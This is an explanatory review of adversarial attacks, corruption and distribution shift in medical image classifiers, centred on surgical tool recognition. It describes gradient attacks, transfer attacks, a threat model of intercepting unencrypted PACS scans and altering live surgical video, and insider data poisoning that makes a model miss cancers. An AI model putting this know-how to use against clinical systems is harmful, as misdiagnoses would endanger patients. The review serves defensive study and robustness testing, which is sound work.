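# Adversarial attacks and distribution shift in medical image analysis, with surgical tool recognition as a case

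## What these systems do and how they are scored

Medical image analysis is the use of software to find or identify things in clinical images, such as a collapsed lung on an X-ray, a melanoma in a photograph of skin, or a pair of scissors in a video of an operation. The software is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings are learned from labelled examples. Such a network can do well on test images and still fail in a hospital. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters an image, by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Images can also change without anyone intending harm, for example because the hospital has bought a new camera or the room is full of smoke.

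Surgical video is exposed to both adversarial attacks and distribution shift. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small holes in the abdomen and watches the instruments on a screen, so every operation has a camera feed. The most studied procedure is cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder.

### From pixels to a label

Twinanda, Shehata and colleagues (2016) described EndoNet, which they believed was the first convolutional network (the standard type for images) to perform several recognition tasks on laparoscopic video. It is old, but its path from frame to label is easy to follow, and later systems keep the same outline.

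The camera records 25 frames a second, and the software keeps one of them. Each frame measures 854 by 480 pixels, and each pixel is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which makes about 1.2 million numbers per frame. The software resizes the frame and passes it through five convolutional layers, which slide small grids of numbers across the image, multiplying and adding at every position. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, while later layers respond to larger shapes. Two further layers combine these responses, and a last layer produces seven numbers, one for each tool.

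Each of the seven outputs can be any number, so the sigmoid function, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If the output for the hook is 2.2, the hook's score is 0.90. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, this frame gets the label "hook present". Each tool is decided separately, since a frame may show three tools or none.

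A system's measured performance depends on the choice of threshold and on what counts as a detection. Twinanda and colleagues tested how reliably EndoNet detects the clipper, which closes off the duct and artery before the surgeon cuts them, and set a high threshold to limit false alarms. The network found 60 of the clipper's 61 appearances, with a false positive rate of 8.3%. But the team counted an appearance as found if the network flagged even one frame of it, a generous rule. The same outputs would give worse results if the network had to be right every second.

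The numbers in the grids and in the later layers are the network's weights. AlexNet, the older network that EndoNet extends, has more than 60 million of them. Training sets their values by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the current scores are. For a tool that is present the loss is −log(score), and for an absent one it is −log(1 − score). A hook score of 0.90 therefore costs 0.11 if the hook is there and 2.30 if it isn't. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats; for EndoNet the Strasbourg team took 50,000 such steps, with 50 frames in each. (The same calculation works for pixels, which is what many attacks exploit.)

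Only about 86,000 labelled frames were available to train those 60 million weights, so Twinanda and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network. They took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled everyday photographs, gave the new output layers random weights, and continued training on surgical frames. Much of the earlier training carries over because both kinds of image contain basic features such as edges.

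### What the outputs are for

Still-image systems mostly perform classification, taking one image and returning one diagnosis or a short list of them. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three typical classifiers for *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). The networks looked for diabetic retinopathy severe enough to need referral in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified skin images. In many clinics a doctor also reads the image, but this is no longer guaranteed. Finlayson and colleagues note that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first computer vision algorithm for diagnosis without a clinician's input.

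Systems that analyze surgical video produce a wider range of outputs. The simplest is tool presence, a list of the instruments visible in the frame. Tool segmentation marks the pixels that belong to each instrument, which a system needs in order to draw on the surgeon's screen or keep a robot arm clear of obstacles. Phase recognition identifies the stage of the operation, such as "clipping and cutting". An action triplet consists of an instrument, a verb and a target, such as "grasper, retract, gallbladder".

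How much a mistake matters depends on when somebody uses the output. Twinanda and colleagues tested EndoNet as a way to index a video archive, and it placed 89% of phase boundaries within 30 seconds of the human annotation. A librarian or surgeon can correct the rest without time pressure. Use during an operation is harder because the system has only the frames recorded so far. Under that restriction, EndoNet's pipeline identified the phase correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 92.0% when it had the whole video.

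The uses during surgery are also the ones that can affect the patient. Twinanda and colleagues suggest that a tool that does not belong in the current phase could warn of a complication, and that the bipolar forceps deserve attention because surgeons generally use them to stop bleeding. *Deep Learning Methods for the Detection and Recognition of Surgical Tools* (Nwoye, 2021) lists safety monitoring, decision support and automatic notification among possible uses during surgery, with written reports and skill assessment afterwards. An operation of average length in the Strasbourg videos, 38.4 minutes, yields about 2,300 frames and 16,000 yes-or-no tool labels, too many for anyone to check by hand. The surgeon can see on the screen that a label is wrong, but only by looking at the label instead of the patient, and has no prompt to look when an alarm fails to sound.

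### The datasets that recur

Most published work on tool recognition uses Cholec80, a dataset that Twinanda and colleagues assembled for EndoNet. It contains videos of 80 gallbladder removals by 13 surgeons at the University Hospital of Strasbourg, with labels for seven tools and seven phases at one frame per second. The annotators counted a tool as present if at least half of its tip was visible. This rule is sensible but arbitrary, so some errors are borderline cases, such as a tip that is 45% visible. Forty videos were used for training and forty for testing.

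CholecT45 adds the action triplets. It contains 45 videos and 90,489 frames, again at one per second. Its 100 triplet classes are built from six instruments, ten verbs and 15 targets. The specimen bag, a tool in Cholec80, is a target here. Nwoye and Padoy (2022), in *Data Splits and Metrics for Method Benchmarking on Surgical Action Triplet Datasets*, define the official test procedure. They divide the videos into five groups of nine, then train a model on four groups and test it on the fifth, repeating this five times with a different test group each time. Each video must stay within one group because frames a second apart can be nearly identical.

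Every CholecT45 video is also in Cholec80, so a model trained on one dataset may be tested on the same operation in the other. Their labels do not match exactly. *SurgStreamer* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring surgical video, keeps the two datasets apart because they follow different protocols for instrument presence. All the videos come from one hospital. Twinanda and colleagues themselves warned that this could reduce how well a network generalises, and asked other institutions to open their data. Some have done so. HeiChole, for instance, has 33 gallbladder removals from three German centres, though its labels pool the hook and the bipolar forceps into one category.

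For still images, many experiments use MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) has 12 sets of two-dimensional images, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal photographs, with 708,069 images in total. It also has six sets of three-dimensional scans. Every two-dimensional image is 28 by 28 pixels, so experiments need little computing power, but nearly all the detail a radiologist would look at is lost. The chest X-rays were originally 1,024 by 1,024, about 1,300 times as many pixels. A later release offers sizes up to 224 by 224. A successful attack on the 28-by-28 images is evidence only about classifiers of images that small, so researchers have to repeat the test at full size before applying the result to a hospital system.

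### Three scores

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is misleading when one answer is rare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Surgical Tool Recognition via HMM-Stabilized Deep Learning* that scissors appear in only 1.76% of Cholec80 frames. A program that always answers "no scissors" would be right on 98.2% of those frames without ever detecting scissors.

**Balanced accuracy** corrects this by averaging the share of correct answers on frames with the tool and the share on frames without it. A program that never reports scissors gets (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%. Suppose a model detects scissors in 132 of the 176 frames that contain them (75%) and correctly reports none in 9,333 of the other 9,824 (95%). Its balanced accuracy is 85%, although its plain accuracy of 94.7% is lower than the first program's.

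**Average precision** (AP) measures performance without a threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged frames that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found. With frames ranked from highest score to lowest, AP is the average of the precision at each frame where recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise. For example, suppose five frames have clipper scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the clipper is present in the first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first frame, where recall rises to 1/2, and 2/3 at the third, where recall rises to 1. AP is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83, usually written as 83. Nwoye and Padoy compute AP for each class within each video, then average over videos and finally over classes.

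An attack that lowers all the scores but keeps their order doesn't change AP. If all five scores were halved, AP would still be 83, but at a threshold of 0.5 no frame would be labelled as containing the clipper. AP also depends on how common a tool is. A random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the percentage of frames that contain the tool, which is about 56 for the hook and 2 for scissors. The table lists tool frequencies from Wang and colleagues alongside EndoNet's results.

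| Tool | What it does | Share of Cholec80 frames | EndoNet AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | cuts and dissects with electric current | 55.88% | 95.6 |
| Grasper | holds and pulls tissue | 55.60% | 84.8 |
| Specimen bag | carries the gallbladder out | 6.21% | 86.8 |
| Irrigator | rinses and sucks away fluid | 5.32% | 74.4 |
| Bipolar | seals bleeding vessels | 4.81% | 86.9 |
| Clipper | places clips on duct and artery | 3.24% | 80.1 |
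| Scissors | cut | 1.76% | 58.6 |

The mean of 81.0 does not show the weakness on scissors, which Twinanda and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples and to the resemblance between scissors and graspers.

Whole triplets are much harder to recognize than tools alone. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Why Deep Surgical Models Fail?*, ran three triplet models on CholecT45, and the best version reached an AP of 88.5 for the instrument but only 26.3 for instrument, verb and target together. Scores have since improved. *CurConMix+* (2026) reports 90.4 and 37.7 for a newer model. *TRCoRSurg* (2026) reports 38.9 for triplets with another model, but its frame count for CholecT45 is the one Nwoye and Padoy give for the 50-video version, so the scores may not be directly comparable. Because clean triplet scores are this low, an attack can remove fewer points, and a small absolute drop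 may be a large share of the clean score.

**Dice** measures how well a model segments an image. It is twice the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotator marked, divided by the number the model marked plus the number the annotator marked. If the annotator marks 1,000 pixels as hook, the model marks 800, and 720 are in both, Dice is 2 × 720/(1,000 + 800) = 0.80. A model that marked nothing in that frame would have a Dice of zero, even though it would be right about more than 99% of the pixels.

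### One frame, altered in three ways

A perturbation is any change added to a frame's pixel values. In the earlier frame, the hook scored 0.90. An attacker might be allowed to shift each colour value in that frame by at most 4 of its 255 steps, a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε = 4/255. The attacker works out which values to raise and which to lower, and the hook's score drops to, say, 0.10, although the hook looks the same on screen. The altered frame is called an adversarial example.

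The score can also fall without an attacker. When the hook burns tissue, smoke turns the picture grey and the score drops. Degradation that nobody designed to mislead the model is called a corruption. It usually changes the pixel values far more than an attacker does, and the surgeon sees it too. Blood on the lens and blur from a moving camera are also corruptions, and Twinanda and colleagues name both among the ordinary difficulties of laparoscopic video.

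In the third case the picture is clear, but it comes from another hospital, with a different camera and instruments from a different manufacturer. This is distribution shift, in which the images as a whole differ from the training data, rather than a single frame having been altered. EndoNet detected the bipolar forceps easily, partly because of their blue shaft, and would lose that clue in a hospital that buys another colour. Twinanda and colleagues encountered this problem with seven more videos from a Munich hospital. They tested only phase recognition on them, because the tools were of other types and looked different from those EndoNet was designed to detect.

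An adversarial example differs from random noise in that its effect depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which named adversarial examples and first described them in deep networks, compared the two on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Designed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. A model that copes well with smoke and blur may therefore have no protection against an attacker, so resistance to corruption and resistance to attack need separate tests.

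Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Finlayson and colleagues trace them to spam, whose senders used misspellings and carefully chosen harmless words to get past filters. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues attacked their retinal, chest and skin image classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) lists their work and a 2018 study by Paschali and colleagues as the two studies of such attacks on medical images up to that point. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues perturbed frames to investigate why models that recognize surgical action triplets fail, in what they believed was the first study of that question.

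## Why small image changes and new hospitals can mislead a classifier

A change too small to see can alter a network's answer for two reasons. An image contains many pixel values, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score. Networks also learn faint patterns that predict the label well but are easy to reverse. Images from a new hospital often mislead a network for a different reason. The network may have learned clues that predict the label only where its training images were collected.

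### How tiny changes add up

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, starting from the simplest classifier there is. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for an image x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and it falls by

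ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but the sum gets a new term for every pixel value.

A surgical frame resized to 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 154,587 inputs. Suppose the values are scaled from 0 to 1, so that one of the 255 steps is 1/255, and every weight is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. With ε = 1/255, the attacker moves the score by 154,587 × 0.001/255, or about 0.61. If changes of the same size are given random signs instead, most of them cancel out. The typical movement (the standard deviation) is then √154,587 × 0.001/255, or about 0.0015, so the attack moves the score about 393 times as far as random changes typically do.

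The hook from the earlier example had an output of 2.2 and a score of 0.90. If the classifier were linear with these weights, an attack with ε = 4/255 would lower the output by 2.42, to −0.22. The hook's score would become 0.44, and at a threshold of 0.5 the label "hook present" would disappear. Random changes of the same size would typically move the output by 0.006, leaving the score at 0.90. To match even the 1/255 attack, random noise would have to shift each value by about 393 steps, and there are only 255. I have made up the weight of 0.001, but the ratio of 393 doesn't depend on it: it is the square root of the number of inputs. (If the weights differ in size, the ratio is smaller.)

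A team that adds random noise to its test frames and sees no loss of accuracy has learned almost nothing about how its classifier would handle an attack. Training on random noise also does little to protect a network. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. They then trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise as large as the attack. It still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the type of noise.

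Deep networks are not linear, although they consist largely of linear parts. To attack one, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This treats the network as if it were linear between the original image and the altered one.

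Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they behave like one linear classifier in one region of possible images and like another in the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exactly where these pieces begin and end along the straight line from an image to its adversarial copy. If the linear explanation were exactly right, both images would lie on the same piece. Instead, the line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, and the gradients along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. The networks were small and classified digits and tiny photographs, so that figure may not carry over to a surgical system. Still, this result means that the sum of weights cannot predict how far a deep network's score will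 fall.

Testing a classifier with only the single-step method can make it seem much more robust than it is. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, by Ma, Niu and colleagues, includes a melanoma classifier with 87.62% accuracy on clean images. At ε = 1/255, its accuracy fell to 29.98% under the single-step method and to 0.43% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each.

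### Patterns that predict well and break easily

The arithmetic explains how an attacker can change a score, but not why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights respond to real information. Training rewards a network for getting labels right, so it can learn any pattern that helps, whether or not a person could see it.

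"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each image within a set limit. A nonrobust feature has a positive average on clean images but not on images changed in this way.

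A feature can be an excellent predictor and still be nonrobust. For example, a faint pattern averaged over thousands of pixels might typically be one grey step above zero in frames with a hook and one step below in frames without, varying by about half a step from frame to frame. If the variation follows a bell curve, the sign of the pattern alone gives the right answer about 98% of the time. The average of y × f(x) is 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to four steps can lower that average to 1 − 4 = −3, and the sign is then wrong in almost every frame. A surgeon would not notice the pattern or the change. The same attack could reduce a contrast of 60 steps along the edge of the hook only to 52, by darkening the bright side by four steps and brightening the dark side by four.

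To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered each training image slightly so that this classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the image with that class. An image labelled "ship" might still look like a cat. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%.

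The alterations might have left slight visible traces of the new class, and the network might have learned from those. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh, who found that such leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. The result of their second experiment is harder to explain this way. They relabelled every class as another by a fixed rule, so that, for example, all the images labelled "ship" might show cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call cats ships and do badly on the test, but the new network scored 43.7%.

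The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another. Networks trained on similar images tend to learn similar nonrobust features, so reversing one of those features affects all of the networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also misled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had given a simpler, compatible explanation, that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights.

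Nonrobust features probably don't explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite some, built by Nakkiran, from which a new network could not learn to classify. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives a geometric explanation, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. People can also perceive some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would choose, with accuracy well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested. The relabelling experiment does show that at least some of the weakness comes from patterns that work on new images, so memorised noise in the training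 set can't be the full explanation.

### The relabelling test on medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five MedMNIST datasets: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound.

1. They trained a network on the original images, starting from random weights. Weights from a network trained on everyday photographs would have brought in features from outside the medical data.
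2. They took the training images that this network classified correctly, picked a random target class for each, and used 100 steps of PGD with ε = 4/255 to make the network choose that class.
3. They replaced each label with the target class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled.
4. They trained a second network on the relabelled images alone and tested it on the original test set.

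On PathMNIST, the tissue slides, the second network had a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did well above chance on the other three datasets. Because the labels were random, as in the first CIFAR-10 experiment, leakage may account for a small part of the PathMNIST score, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole 48-point gap over guessing.

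Mouton and colleagues then asked what happens when a network relies less on these features. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from new adversarial examples generated throughout training. They tested both kinds of network on clean images, on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and altered contrast, and against a strong set of attacks.

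| Balanced accuracy | PathMNIST | OctMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Ordinary training, corrupted images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial training, corrupted images | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| Ordinary training, attack at 4/255 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Adversarial training, attack at 4/255 | 57.45% | 59.00% |

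A network that gives up some accuracy on clean images may do much better on corrupted ones. On the retinal scans in OctMNIST, accuracy fell by about 10 points on clean images and rose by 33 on corrupted ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how often images are corrupted. If these figures held in a clinic, ordinary training would be the better choice only if fewer than about one image in four was corrupted.

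The experiment is less conclusive about why accuracy under corruption improved. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general, which could help with noise and blur regardless of which features the network uses. Mouton and colleagues also note that they did not train any network on the corruptions, an obvious alternative that might narrow the gap. They used one network design and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The corruptions were artificial, so the gains may not appear on images from another hospital. On PneumoniaMNIST, adversarial training did not give the best result under corruption.

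### Is medicine a special case?

Finlayson and colleagues argued that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks because of the money at stake and technical weaknesses. In medical imaging, the technical weaknesses usually cited are fine texture, oversized networks, small datasets and uniform images.

Ma and colleagues examined the texture of medical images and the networks that classify them. They attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Two of their multi-step attacks, with a perturbation limit of ε = 1/255, reduced accuracy on the retinal and chest images from over 90% to zero. Earlier attacks on everyday photographs often needed more than 8/255, so they concluded that medical images are much easier to attack. The comparison is unfair because the attacks on photographs had to produce a particular wrong label, out of 1,000 in the case of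 ImageNet, while the medical attacks could produce any wrong label. Forcing a particular error is harder, which must account for some of the difference.

A further problem is that the chest X-ray classifier was poor at telling diseased images from healthy ones. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.99%, but its AUC was only 61.25%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was probably high largely because one answer was far more common than the other. How easily this classifier breaks is therefore weak evidence of how easily a good one would break.

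To examine the role of texture, Ma and colleagues mapped the pixels to which each network's output was most sensitive. In some medical images, these pixels covered a much larger area than in everyday photographs, including tissue irrelevant to the diagnosis. This gives an attacker more places where small changes can affect the output. They consider texture only a partial explanation, because photographs can also have complex textures.

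Ma and colleagues consider the size of the networks a more important cause. Hospitals and researchers often apply a large network designed for ImageNet to a medical question with two possible answers. Ma and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose far more steeply for medical images than for photographs, which they attribute to using an overly complex network for a simple task. The plots fit that explanation but do not test it, because the size of the network stayed the same.

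Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a simple five-layer network with four versions of ResNet, a widely used deeper design. All of them classified about 95% to 97% of clean images correctly. Under the PGD attack, the five-layer network still classified 88.37% of chest X-rays correctly, while ResNet-50, the largest network, classified only 0.83% correctly. On skin images, the figures were 92.63% and 43.63%.

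These differences are large partly because Rodriguez and colleagues tabulated the attack strength at which the gap between networks was widest. Size also does not fully explain their results. Among the ResNets on skin images, the largest did better under PGD than the two middle-sized ones. The five-layer network differs from the ResNets in design as well as size, so its design may explain some of its advantage. By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Imaging* (Papakostas, 2021) reports that a 2018 study by Paschali and colleagues found deeper classifiers more robust. Choosing the smallest network that does the job, as Rodriguez and colleagues recommend, has little downside, but it does not replace the attack test.

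Small datasets might make a network fragile by leading it to learn accidental patterns, but the evidence for this is even weaker. The networks that Mouton and colleagues trained in the ordinary way failed almost completely under attack on all five datasets, including the large ones, so more data evidently does not remove the problem. It might still help, but none of these studies tested how much by training one network on different amounts of the same data.

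The remaining reason is that medical images are uniform. Radiographers position patients in standard ways, and a department may use the same machine for years, so an attacker doesn't need to allow for changes in angle or lighting. This is plausible for X-rays but much less so for laparoscopic video, where the camera moves constantly. None of the experiments above varied how uniform the images were, so the effect of uniformity is unknown.

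Uniformity and simplicity might even help a defender. Ma and colleagues found that the attacks that succeeded so easily were also easy to detect. They trained a second, simple classifier on the numbers in a late layer of each network to separate clean images from adversarial ones. Its AUC was above 98% for every attack on every dataset. Another detector, which measures how far an image lies from the training images of its predicted class, exceeded 99%. On everyday photographs, existing detectors often fell below 80% against some attacks. A detector trained only on single-step attacks also caught the multi-step ones. Detection was probably easy because the attacks shifted the network's response from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image, leaving unusual values in the late layers.

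But all of those attacks aimed only to fool the diagnostic network. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, would also try to keep the late-layer values looking normal. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack concentrated on the diseased area might fool both the network and the detector. They also tested their detectors only on images from the datasets used to train them. Images from a new camera may produce unusual values too, and users would soon switch off a detector that flagged them all.

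### Shortcuts, and why a new hospital is a different problem

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the network should recognize. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a drainage tube in the chest, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have not yet been treated. In gallbladder surgery, surgeons place clips before cutting, so a network could learn that visible clips mean scissors are probably in the frame. This shortcut would fail when a surgeon cuts with a different instrument.

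Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness as an average over one particular source of images, which explains why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. If the test images come from the same hospital as the training images, a shortcut is just as useful in the test and raises the score. In Cholec80, the training and test sets contain different operations, but all of them took place in Strasbourg.

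A shortcut can be easy to see, like the blue shaft that helped EndoNet detect the bipolar forceps. The colour is a robust feature because a change of four grey steps cannot turn blue into grey, but it does not help in a hospital whose forceps are a different colour. The table gives four examples of features a tool recogniser might learn. Only the blue shaft comes from a published account, and the rest are illustrations.

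| Pattern | After a tiny deliberate change | In a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the hook's tip | still works | works if the hook has the same shape |
| Blue shaft of the bipolar forceps | still works | fails if the shaft is another colour |
| Faint texture of the metal | can be reversed | works if the camera records it |
| Faint trace of one camera's image compression | can be reversed | fails with another camera |

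A common explanation for both attacks and distribution shift is that networks rely on fragile patterns. This is right for faint patterns that a corruption can also destroy, such as fine detail wiped out by blur or heavy compression. The figures from Mouton and colleagues fit this account well. Under corruption, which removed the information, the ordinary network for retinal scans had a balanced accuracy of 27.72%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Under attack it scored about zero, far worse than guessing, because the attacker had altered the information to indicate the wrong class.

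The shared explanation fails for PneumoniaMNIST. There, the network trained only on nonrobust features still did well on corrupted images but got nothing right under attack, because its features were easy to reverse deliberately but hard to destroy by accident. The blue shaft is the opposite case, since tiny image changes don't affect it but it stops being a useful clue when the supplier changes. Adversarial training would not discourage a network from using the shaft. It teaches the network to ignore faint clues, so it might make the network depend even more on conspicuous ones like the shaft.

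## Who could alter an image, and where

The attacks described so far require someone who can change an image before the network processes it. To judge the risk, a hospital has to identify who could do this. Security teams record this in a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can access and know, and what they want.

A testable threat needs more detail than "a hacker might change the X-rays." Suppose an insurer pays a dermatologist for removing a mole only if a classifier calls the mole malignant. The dermatologist wants benign moles classified as malignant. She takes the photographs herself and can alter them for as long as she likes before sending them in, but she has no access to the insurer's computers. To test this threat, a team should alter images of benign moles without using the classifier's weights and check that a human auditor would still accept the photographs.

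The possible attacks depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. The dermatologist could still try a transfer attack, in which she trains a substitute classifier on public images of moles, alters her photograph until the substitute gives the wrong answer, and hopes that the insurer's classifier makes the same mistake.

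### The path of a stored scan

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues traced a scan's route through a typical hospital, using technical literature, commercial products and their own surveys of hospitals. A technician controls the scanner from a computer, which sends the images over the hospital network to a central archive called a PACS. The archive stores them in a standard format called DICOM. The radiologist opens the images on a workstation and writes a report. A separate radiology information system delivers the report to the doctor who ordered the scan. A classifier often runs on another computer that receives its own copy of the images.

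The table applies this route to a threat model. Its last column is a judgement about small changes, because nobody has tested most of these cases in a working hospital.

| Point on the path | Who has access | What they could change | What a clinician might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner, before capture | staff in the room, maintenance engineers | what the device sees, for example with a patch on a lens | the same odd mark in every image |
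| Scanner's computer | technicians, the manufacturer's engineers | every image from that scanner | nothing, as no clean copy exists |
| Hospital network | IT staff, contractors | images on their way to the archive | nothing, unless the scanner kept a copy |
| Archive | administrators, the software supplier | any stored image, including old ones | a mismatch with an earlier report |
| Radiologist's workstation | the radiologist, IT staff | images opened on that computer | a difference from the same image on another screen |
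| Classifier's input | IT staff, the classifier's supplier | only the copy that the classifier reads | a result that doesn't fit the picture |

An attacker who controls the archive can reach every scan, while one who controls a workstation can reach only the scans opened there. Outsiders can also get in. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues counted 842 PACS servers visible from the internet. With one hospital's permission, they also intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner and confirmed that they could alter such scans. The hospital's network carried the images unencrypted. The software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

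One hospital in 2019 is weak evidence about hospitals today, but they replace imaging equipment slowly. Hardner (2026) quotes an industry source who says an imaging device lasts seven to ten years on average, so some scanners from that period are probably still in use.

The most direct protection is a digital signature. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a short code from the image, and the viewing software checks the code before showing the image. Any perturbation, even of a single pixel, makes the check fail. DICOM files already have a place for signatures, though Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS use them. A signature can't detect a change made before signing, such as a patch on the lens. It also has to be checked before any software resizes or compresses the image, because these routine steps change the pixels too.

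### Why live video is different

In keyhole surgery, the camera sends its signal to a processor, which adjusts colour and brightness and passes the video to the screens in the operating room. A tool recogniser may receive a second copy. Mirsky and colleagues studied stored scans, so the risks to surgical video have to be inferred from its timing and how the equipment is wired. *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies*, a 2026 review, lists data being altered between sensors and clinical systems among the risks of connected devices.

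An attacker can spend an hour altering a stored X-ray but has far less time with live surgical video. At 25 frames a second, each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, so a 20-step PGD attack, which calculates one gradient per step, has at most two milliseconds for each gradient. An attack that fell behind would delay the picture, and a surgeon guiding instruments by that picture would soon notice. If the recogniser reads only one frame a second and the attacker alters only the recogniser's copy of the video, the attacker has a full second for each frame.

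The attacker can also do the calculation in advance. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that misleads a model on most images, so software only has to add it to each frame. Finlayson and colleagues describe a physical version in which an ophthalmologist sticks a specially designed patch to the lens of a retinal camera so that another company's software classifies every eye as diseased. During surgery, a fixed pattern would have to keep working while the camera moves and smoke comes and goes.

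It matters just as much whether the attacker changes the video before or after it splits between the surgeon's screen and the recogniser. If the change comes before the split, the surgeon sees the altered frames too, so the changes have to be small to go unnoticed. If the attacker changes only the recogniser's copy, nobody is watching it, so the changes can be any size, and the attacker could even substitute footage from another operation. The surgeon's only clue would be labels that don't match the screen. A test limited to small changes, such as ε = 4/255, would underestimate what this attacker could do.

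Recorded operations are closer to stored X-rays. Somebody who submits a video for a skill assessment can alter it at leisure.

### Altering the training data instead

The input attacks described above change the images a finished model reads, whereas data poisoning changes the images or labels used to train it. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) set out a threat model for data poisoning that is a useful pattern because it specifies what the attacker cannot do. The attacker is an insider whose job includes handling training data, such as a radiology technician or a research coordinator. This person knows roughly what type of network the hospital uses, but has no access to the model's code, the training computers or the system in use.

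In one hypothetical case, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The model then misses early lung cancers in particular groups of patients, and the hospitals discover this only years later. A poisoned model can do well on ordinary test images because it fails only when a chosen feature is present. Signing images at the scanner wouldn't help if the insider changes the labels, and a perturbation test might never include the feature that triggers the failure. The developer needs a record of who supplied and labelled each training example.

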